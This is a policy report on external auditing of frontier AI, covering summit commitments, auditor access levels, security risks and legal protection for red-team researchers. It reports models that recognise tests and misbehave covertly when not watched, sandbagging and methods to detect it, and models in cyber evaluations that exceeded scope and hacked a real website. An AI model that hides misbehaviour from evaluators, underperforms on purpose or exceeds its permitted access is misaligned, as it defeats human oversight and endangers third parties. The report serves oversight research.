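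Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and commit it to not developing or deploying a model if it could not do so. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archive copy of the full text, adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This would give an auditor a more definite standard than the Hiroshima Code, which asked for risk policies but not for thresholds.

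Under the first commitment, companies assessing risks should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent third-party evaluators or the company's home government. This is more specific than the Code about who the outsiders are. But a company only has to consider results that exist, and only when it thinks this appropriate, so it could keep the commitment without inviting outside evaluators. The signatories separately affirmed that they would follow current best practice, including external red teaming and rewards for outsiders who find faults. The text does not mention how much access a tester should get.

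Under the seventh commitment, companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether the test of proportion applies to both exceptions or only to commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, a company could withhold anything that increased risk even slightly, however much the public would gain from knowing it. Each company also decides for itself whether an exception applies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described the promise as limited because of these exceptions.

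Under the Seoul text, companies should share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The text does not say which details a government should receive, or when, and companies could reasonably disagree about both. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) took up this question.

In the eighth commitment, the most interesting for audits, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework and whether they have followed it. An outsider who checks whether a company has followed its own framework is in effect auditing it. The words "if at all" mean that no company has to arrange such a check, but a company that keeps this commitment has to say so if no outsider is involved. Neither the Code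 nor the Bletchley Declaration called for even this disclosure.

### How the companies' frameworks scored

Four more companies later joined the original 16. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. The number was still 12 in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. That month, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored all 12 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

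They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They then scored each of the 12 frameworks on every criterion, and published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%. This counters the objection that the criteria ask for the impossible, because at least one competitor had already written down each of the practices behind that score.

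Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving an internal audit department, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Companies could have gained most in governance by copying one another, raising the median score from 20% to a possible 75%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which would leave an auditor with little to check. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

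These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. A company could publish a framework that meets the Seoul wording and still score badly, because the standards in aviation and nuclear power are stricter. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that some of their scoring is subjective. They also judged only what companies had written, so a score is too low for a company that does more than its framework requires and too high for one that ignores it.

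Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. At Seoul, the companies had agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach, including the reasons for it. If the changes were as poorly explained as the study suggests, those companies probably broke that promise, but no one is responsible for deciding whether they did.

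### Paris and New Delhi

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's declaration added nothing on outside testing. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and gave more attention to jobs, the environment and wider access to AI. The UK and the US did not sign.

In New Delhi in 2026, developers made new commitments, two of which the OECD has added to its questionnaire. They agreed to publish statistics, drawn from anonymised data, on how people use their models, and to evaluate how well the models work in a range of languages and cultures. For under-represented languages, they would "collaborate with local ecosystems" to design and run the evaluations. For example, a national AI institute might test a chatbot in a language that none of the developer's staff speak.

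Both commitments would help. Usage is one of the subjects developers disclose least about, and an American company is unlikely to find every fault in a model's Swahili by itself. But neither involves outsiders in checking for the severe risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. They are more specific than the Seoul text about what companies should publish, though the figures would cover customers' behaviour, not whether a model had failed a safety test.

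### The proposed Manchester Compact

The British government returned to the subject of independent checks in late November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for an international agreement, which he named the Manchester Compact. He hopes to reach it in 2027, during the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China.

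*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives four "guardrails" for the agreement. One is that developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and be "quick to report incidents". Another is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". The other two are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

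The proposal on independent experts is closer to an audit than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It covers how developers manage risks, including their decisions and procedures as well as their models, and omits the qualifier "if at all" used in the Seoul commitments. Burnham also wants developers to disclose what they know, whereas the Declaration encouraged them to be open only about their plans.

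But each of these points is a single line that leaves out the difficult details. "Independent experts" could mean a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a firm that the developer hires. Experts who "can check" a company need access to its records, but the proposal does not specify any access or whether the experts could publish what they find. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute, which they can presumably decline.

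Some of the details may come from the institute, which planned to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A British law could settle others, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces one, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Seeking agreement first is risky because a compact that needs the consent of every G20 member could easily end up as general as the text China signed at Bletchley, which did not mention outside testers. The governments that wanted a testing plan there went ahead without China.

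## How much access an audit needs: the argument from 2024 to 2026

Governments and companies kept promising outside tests without specifying what the testers should be able to see. In January 2024, 21 researchers, mostly from universities, argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) that auditors needed to see inside the model and the company's records. They pointed out that every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box.

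### Five kinds of access

Casper and colleagues divided access into five kinds. Black-box access, the most limited, covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model. The auditor can read the weights, the activations (numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (which show how the output would shift if an input or weight changed slightly), and can fine-tune the model. De facto white-box access allows the same analyses through a controlled interface that prevents the auditor from copying the weights.

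The fifth kind, outside-the-box access, covers the developer's code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results for the model. Even full access to the model does not replace this information. An auditor could not tell from a full copy of the weights that the company had left a bad internal test result out of the system card.

One argument against relying on black-box access is that a model can receive a practically unlimited variety of inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model is safe. Black-box auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a harmful request fails, they may not know whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it, which matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. A developer that knows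 the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors cannot resolve these problems by asking the model to explain its answers, because its explanations often don't match how it reached them.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers for conservative and liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and compare them. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model cannot be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Finding no trace would be strong evidence, but a capable model's activations will probably contain a trace of what a user has just told it, and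 finding one would not show that the model uses it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and recommends it because it carries less risk than deeper access and works whatever the system's design. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum may still not be enough. But the paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is no longer a safe assumption for frontier models, which sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

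Casper and colleagues also worried about incentives. A weak audit can give the public false confidence, and routine black-box auditing could become a legal standard. They cited Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. They also accepted that deep access does not guarantee a good audit, since auditors can still have the wrong incentives. Their most modest request was that auditors report what access they had. Reporting this takes little effort, and nobody can interpret an audit's result without it.

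### What an auditor might receive

Research since 2024 has mostly supported the technical argument, though largely on models with public weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed what access evaluators had received in practice and what else developers could give them. They found that white-box methods had been most useful for uncovering hidden behaviour in models with public weights. As far as they could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tried these methods on a closed model.

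The simplest form of extra access is more queries. Ordinary customers face rate limits, but auditors need many queries because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, an auditor needs about 2,300 attempts to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. If the answer is a single word or letter, an auditor who can see log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities for each possible next word) can work out the 40% from one attempt. Log-probabilities help much less with a task that takes an AI agent several hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Tests of agents need tools, realistic environments and far more computing power.

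Auditors can also ask for a version of the model without safety training, or with its filters switched off. This helps them tell whether a model that fails a dangerous task is unable to do it or is refusing. The reasoning text that many models write before they answer can also help auditors tell the difference, and it sometimes shows a model planning something it shouldn't. Customers may see only a summary of this text.

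Fine-tuning lets an auditor check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that the developer's safety training had suppressed. An auditor with access to activations can look for signs that the model represents information that doesn't appear in its output, such as that it is being tested. Access to weights and gradients also allows automated searches for failures that a person would be unlikely to find. Versions of the model saved during training show when a behaviour appeared and whether an attempt to remove it worked.

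Information about training data helps auditors predict what a model may have learned and judge whether the data included the test questions. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between a list of the dangerous topics in the data, figures for how much of the data covers them, and a detailed breakdown with examples. They found no frontier company that appeared to have provided more than the list.

Documents also vary in depth. An auditor might see the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the methods of the company's own tests, or complete test reports with transcripts. In one case, METR received only an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation had some value, but METR could not check it.

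A developer's staff can save auditors a lot of work. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and the developer's engineers already have them. Staff may also be able to explain why the company dropped a test or overruled a warning when the records don't. OpenAI's protocol for evaluators working inside the company, published in November 2026, has a section on discussions with employees.

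Evaluators also need time to use this access. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly run tests they already have and find the obvious problems. During a longer evaluation, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it releases.

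### Access levels and the EU's standard of "appropriate" access

The EU Code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Appropriate access may be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, one for each of these standards. These levels describe the access an evaluator receives, unlike Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which grade confidence in the conclusion.

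| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Inputs and outputs, reasoning text, earlier versions, versions without safety training, filters on or off | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filters' responses | AL2, plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards the evaluator's own objective, direct access to filters |
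| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | AL1, plus more settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
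| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1 is demanding. Charnock and colleagues call it "black-box" access, but it includes unfiltered models and reasoning text, which ordinary customers do not get. They also call its time allowance minimal, but 20 business days is about four times what evaluators had received for some recent models.

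The researchers matched the levels to the Code based on their own interpretation. They worked from public information, so they may have missed access that companies gave privately, and they warn that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. If best practice means what developers already accept, developers can also keep the standard low by giving little access.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the levels in May 2026 for a framework written by Hurel and colleagues. That framework puts full reasoning text and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A company that advertises "AL1 access" therefore still needs to list what it provided.

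### Models that recognise tests

The strongest new argument for deeper access is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better in a test than in ordinary use, black-box results will make it look safer than it is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, focuses on this problem.

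Sometimes the model's reasoning text mentions the test. The developers' system cards report this for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. To find out whether these mentions affect behaviour, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions, in which the model misbehaved and concealed it, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer could not have run this experiment, because it requires the ability to edit the reasoning text and have the model continue from there.

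A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos Preview's reasoning text referred to being tested at a rate of 0.8%, while Anthropic's analysis of its activations suggested unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%. A newer method that translates internal activity into text gave signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with tests in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of bad behaviour increased.

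Apollo Research therefore recommends that outside evaluators get access to at least the full reasoning text, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, activations and all relevant tools. If a company's own staff can make a model less able to recognize tests, the company should offer outsiders an equivalent. More generally, Apollo recommends giving evaluators whatever kinds of access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This last recommendation is probably the most useful, because it doesn't depend on predicting which methods will matter next year.

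Anthropic's staff produced the figures for Mythos Preview, and outsiders could not check them without the access under discussion. Editing a model's reasoning may also change its behaviour in other ways. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers, so it would gain from deeper access. It tells evaluators to assume that recognition is always present and always affects black-box results, but rates of 6.5% or 16% do not show that. The assumption is easier to defend as a precaution, because a black-box evaluator cannot reliably tell which results to discount.

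### One claim at each level of access

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of cyberattack skills. The model scores 45%, and the developer claims that the model is not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Sandbagging is a realistic worry, since Apollo Research reports it among the deceptive behaviours seen in models of the generation of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

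With a customer's account, an auditor can confirm the low score but not explain it. The model may lack the skill, safety training may make it refuse, or a filter may be stopping it. The auditor could give it similar tasks in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary work. They would need nearly 1,600 attempts at each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 45% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. A clear gap would count against the developer's claim. If there were no gap, the model might still have recognised both forms as tests.

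AL1 removes some of the innocent explanations. If a version without safety training or filters also scores 45%, refusals are probably not the cause. The auditor can also read the reasoning text. Finding a plan to fail there would badly damage the claim, but finding none is much weaker evidence, as the Mythos Preview figures suggest. The auditor can test earlier versions too. If one of them scored 60%, the developer would need to explain the drop, although it may have removed dangerous knowledge on purpose.

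With AL2, the auditor can fine-tune the model on solutions to a few of the tasks and test it on the rest. If the score jumps to 70% after a few dozen examples, the model probably had the skill already, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model had been holding back or had misunderstood the test. If the score stays at 45%, the model may still have the skill, because the fine-tuning may have been poor. For multiple-choice questions, log-probabilities can show whether the model was close to choosing the right answers.

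AL3 lets the auditor examine the model more directly. The auditor could instruct the model to fail some tasks on purpose, compare its activations with those from genuine failures, build a detector from the differences, and run it on the disputed test. They could also suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did, and see whether the score rises. Neither method is conclusive. A detector built from instructed failures may miss a model that underperforms for some other reason, and suppressing one internal pattern can damage abilities that the test depends on.

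The company's records may show that staff got the same model to score 58% with better tools, or that the version under audit is not the one on sale. Training records may show that the developer accidentally rewarded low scores. In interviews, the auditor can ask whether anyone suspected sandbagging and what happened next. But records and interviews mostly concern what people did and saw, so they cannot rule out behaviour that nobody at the company noticed.

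Even with all this access, the auditor could not certify that the model never underperforms on purpose. They could report that they found no sign of it on these tasks, name their methods, and estimate how large a gap those methods would have caught. The developer might do better to claim that the model cannot reach 50%, since that is what matters for the decision about safeguards. If skilled people with fine-tuning access try hard and cannot get it above 45%, that is useful evidence for the claim, and no one has to establish why the model scored low.

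### The security case against wide access

Any access that helps an auditor could also help someone steal a model. Hurel and colleagues rated each type of access as a high, medium or low contributor to risks such as model theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen login details. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google.

Permission to change a model's internals rated as the riskiest, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Permission to read the internals rated high for theft and accidental exposure, and detailed training data rated high for helping a competitor build a similar model. Ordinary queries and evaluation results had the lowest overall risk, though someone with enough query access can train an imitation of a model on its answers, and attackers can use a list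 of its known weaknesses.

The closest precedent for a leak through outside researchers is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. None of Hurel and colleagues' other examples came from an outside evaluation of a frontier model. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and their ratings are only indicative. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. But an evaluator who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

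Two security incidents at METR in 2026 show that the risk is real. METR (2026) reports that in the first, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine in March, and a faulty login system left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing power, and partly because the developer had provided the credits free and the key had no spending limit.

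In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, a fault in METR's public viewer for test transcripts could have exposed unpublished results, including sensitive models' output that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the fault, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR believes nobody gained access to sensitive information in either incident, but it considers both near misses. It had already earned a security certification and was probably better prepared than most small research groups.

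Deep access can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the evaluation. In August OpenAI (2026) described two cases in which outside partners were testing its models' cyberattack skills with some safeguards lowered. The UK AI Security Institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them explicitly how they could use that access. It identified 19 incidents in which models went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. The institute contained the activity three days after the evaluation began, within about an hour of detecting it.

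In the other case, a test by the testing firm Irregular was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular confirmed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that unintended internet access had led some models to take offensive action in the real world.

These incidents are a good argument for stricter controls but a weaker one for excluding outsiders. The testers had lowered the safeguards because they needed to know what the models could do without them. OpenAI's own containment failed in the Hugging Face incident, so keeping the work in-house would not have removed the danger.

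OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its terms for outside testing. The review was to cover how it agrees the scope of a test, approves internet access and lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, passwords and keys, monitoring, and when to stop. In September it published the principles it wants assessors to follow, which include allowing time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI will also widen access by letting outside bodies assess models during training and internal evaluation as well as before release, on conditions that include strong security practices, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (杨, *OpenAI新举措*).

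### Ways to give access more safely

One answer is to have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, where they can use white-box methods on the company's machines without taking away a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site work, but thought a general system was not feasible at the time. No international body has the authority to inspect AI companies, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. They thought voluntary visits could start sooner. This has now happened to some extent, since the protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes a secure on-site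 environment.

Remote interfaces would give more people access. An auditor could submit an analysis to run on the developer's servers and receive only the result. In one version, the auditor develops the test on a mock model, with full access to it, and then submits the test to run on the real one. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research project, already provides tools for studying the internals of large models remotely. However, some results contain enough information to reconstruct parts of a model, so keeping the weights on the server does not fully protect them. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and for settling those disputes.

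Stronger technical protections are less mature. Secure enclaves are sealed areas of a computer's hardware that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered them the most promising way to protect both the model and the auditor's tests, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, was far from ready for modern language models. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still thought such privacy tools needed to become more efficient and easier to operate.

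In February, a month before the first incident, METR (2026) described how it vets its evaluators and protects confidential information. It checks the backgrounds of new staff and trains them with mock questioning about secrets. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its output, and staff refer to the model by an animal codename even in private conversation. They log in with security keys on approved devices. METR tests its defences at least once a year and gets continuing feedback on them from outside experts. The March incident bypassed many of these precautions because a researcher used a personal machine, and METR has since tightened its rules on where staff may keep its data and keys.

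Graded access limits the damage when vetting fails. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access a particular test requires, with login details that expire automatically. Developers would check evaluators' security before granting access, and evaluators would have to report dangerous discoveries to the developer within a fixed number of hours. Under their proposal, developers are responsible for most technical controls, and the two sides share responsibility for nearly all the remaining measures. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 safely with existing methods.

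Developers could misuse these controls. "Only what the test requires" is a sensible rule, but the developer may decide what that is, and auditors don't know in advance where the problems are. Confidentiality clauses can also silence people, and Tlaie and Farrell warn that legal safeguards should not weaken whistleblower protections.

### What an academic group could get

A university group can have nearly complete access to a model whose weights are public. It can study activations, fine-tune the model and repeat another group's experiment on the same version. This access falls short of AL3 because it usually doesn't include the training data or the company's records, but it is enough to develop and test auditing methods. Most academic evaluation has used open models.

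The position is much worse for closed models. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their ordinary interfaces, and some have offered log-probabilities, so a group may have parts of AL2 without all of AL1. Unfiltered versions and unreleased models are harder to get. A developer would want security similar to METR's, which includes a security lead, an outside security firm and plans to hire a full-time engineer. Few academic groups could pay for that from a research grant. Security is also harder for them because students come and go and many researchers use their own laptops. Few groups could pay for as much computing as METR's attacker consumed in free usage without METR noticing.

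AL1 access through a hosted interface seems realistic for a well-organised group with a developer's support, as does AL2 access for a narrowly defined project. The developer would have to provide most of the security and computing power for either. To get AL3 access to a closed model, individual academics would probably have to work in the developer's secure room or join an established evaluator. None of the four organisations in OpenAI's first phase of embedded assessments (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) is a university.

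Academics could still contribute by developing a method on open models, publishing it, and asking an evaluator with deeper access to run it on a closed one. This would save the evaluator time, and other researchers could check the method without access to the closed model. But the academics would depend on the evaluator's priorities and the developer's permission. Those who want to choose their own questions about a closed model mostly have to work as ordinary customers, under the developer's terms of use.

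## Legal protection for researchers who test without an invitation, 2024 to 2026

Anyone can test a chatbot without an invitation by opening an account, sending the model difficult requests and writing up the answers. Researchers working this way have found many weaknesses in commercial models, including ways to remove a model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. But they must accept the same terms as any other customer, and those terms usually forbid such testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited common tests such as jailbreaking. They asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith testing will not lead to legal action or the loss of an account.

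### One finding, from first test to publication

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write racist abuse in English, but a university researcher suspects it will do so in Zulu. To open an account, she accepts terms of service that include a usage policy against hateful content. Her first test request probably breaks that contract, even if the model refuses. The company is unlikely to sue over a few requests, but the terms typically let it close her account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

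The risk increases when she tests properly. One abusive answer proves little, so she writes a program that sends several thousand requests in both languages. She may run into the account's rate limits, and she looks to the developer's monitoring system like someone mass-producing abuse. If the developer closes the account, she loses the rest of the experiment and any other research that depends on the same account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most of them at Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

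The paper describes the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its authors, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost of repeated suspensions can quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and bans on a person's credit card and email address make it hard to open a new account. In its terms, Midjourney also warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

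Suppose the researcher keeps her account and finds that the model complies with 60% of the Zulu requests and 2% of the English ones. She has to decide whom to tell. The developer's reporting channel may accept only security faults, such as a way into another customer's account, and not racist answers. Researchers also disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to publish the prompts that worked. Some share results only with close contacts, so hardly anyone else can check the work.

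In software security, researchers usually report a fault promptly to the company and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, so that the company can fix it. A researcher who tests AI models could do the same, but the developer may replace the model within 90 days, and her paper would then describe a product that is no longer on sale. Each company's reporting channel also reaches only that company, so if she finds the same weakness in four companies' chatbots, she has to make four reports and may have to wait for the slowest developer before she can publish safely.

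A researcher who tests a model without an invitation is freer to publish than one who joins the developer's own red-teaming programme, but she has less protection while testing. By the time she publishes, the company has her name and a detailed account of how she broke its terms, though she probably hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement. Researchers in a developer's programme have permission to test, but the developer expects strict confidentiality. METR's staff tested GPT-4 under those conditions.

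Longpre and colleagues report that these risks may also lead researchers to pick milder subjects, such as text instead of images. Their evidence shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because it comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, which leave out anyone who was deterred from starting.

### Computer misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to go beyond the access one has in order to obtain information. Companies can also sue for losses. Congress wrote the law with break-ins in mind, and it isn't obvious how it applies to someone who uses her own account to ask a model a forbidden question.

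In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) think a researcher who breaks a provider's terms of use has arguably only broken a contract, not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They rely on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to use a database do not break the Act by using it for an improper purpose. The Court asked whether the person could access the information at all. It did not decide whether someone has to overcome a technical barrier to break the Act, which leaves some doubt about prompts that get round a filter.

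The researcher's position is probably weaker if the developer closes her account and she opens another under a different email address, because the company has told her to stay out and her access looks more clearly unauthorised. In her favour, an American court ruled in 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, that using fake accounts to study whether online algorithms discriminate did not violate the Act. But that case did not involve a chatbot or a researcher whose access a company had withdrawn.

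The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also defines the research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a developer could argue that a model's racist output in Zulu doesn't count as one.

In response to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into the company's model amounted to hacking, according to Longpre and colleagues. That dispute was between two companies, and the harm to AI researchers that Longpre and colleagues document is mostly closed accounts, not lawsuits. But researchers without a legal department may still not want to risk being the first to face such a claim in court.

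European law is no clearer, and a researcher's protection depends on her country. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalise attacks on information systems, but only suggests that they provide legal ways to find and report security gaps. Harrington and Vermeulen report that campaigners sought a full safe harbour in the more recent Cyber Resilience Act. The Act instead contains a passage encouraging member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability.

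### The copyright ruling of October 2024

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's filter is such a measure and that a jailbreak bypasses it. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for one that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI to study bias. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the exemption would also have covered sharing their findings and methods.

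A group of academics supported the request, as did the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research. In a letter that August, the council told the Copyright Office that researchers were already facing such barriers, including blocked prompts, rate limits and restrictions on the model output they could see (Hacking Policy Council, 2024). The Department of Justice and members of Congress also wrote in favour of protecting AI research.

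The request failed. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the Copyright Office's recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). Ritti reports that the Office considered Section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" (*US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*, 2024).

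But the Office's reasoning was more helpful to researchers than its decision. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office did not think Section 1201 covered several common techniques: jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round rate limits. Researchers who do only these things would not need an exemption, and they could cite the Office's view if a company threatened to sue under this section. The Center is sympathetic to the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification, but is frank about its limits.

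The ruling is an interpretation, and a court could disagree with it. It also leaves a gap for people who have to break encryption or similar protections. The U.S. Copyright Office had received no objections to renewing an existing exemption for good-faith security research, so people who break encryption to find a security hole have some protection, but those who do it to find racial bias probably don't. The next round of exemption requests is due in 2027.

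The ruling doesn't affect contracts or the anti-hacking law. A developer probably can't use Section 1201 against a researcher who opens a second account after a ban, but it can close that account too.

### Mozilla's study of access to closed models

Harrington and Vermeulen wrote their report at AWO, a firm that works on data rights, with support from the Mozilla Foundation. They studied the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and interviewed outside researchers. They did most of the work in March and April 2024 and updated parts of it that August. They left out Meta because anyone could download its Llama 2 model and test it without an account. They relied largely on Longpre and colleagues for information about suspensions, so the two studies are not independent evidence on that subject.

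Longpre and colleagues found that developers decide which researchers to help, and can therefore favour work that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection ran programmes through which academics could apply for subsidised access. Their selection processes were somewhat unclear, and decisions took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues also reported that some applicants without connections never heard back, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

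The price of commercial accounts with high enough limits can be another barrier. The National AI Research Resource, a US public programme, distributes some donated credits to US-based researchers. OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety, so they would not have paid for the Zulu test.

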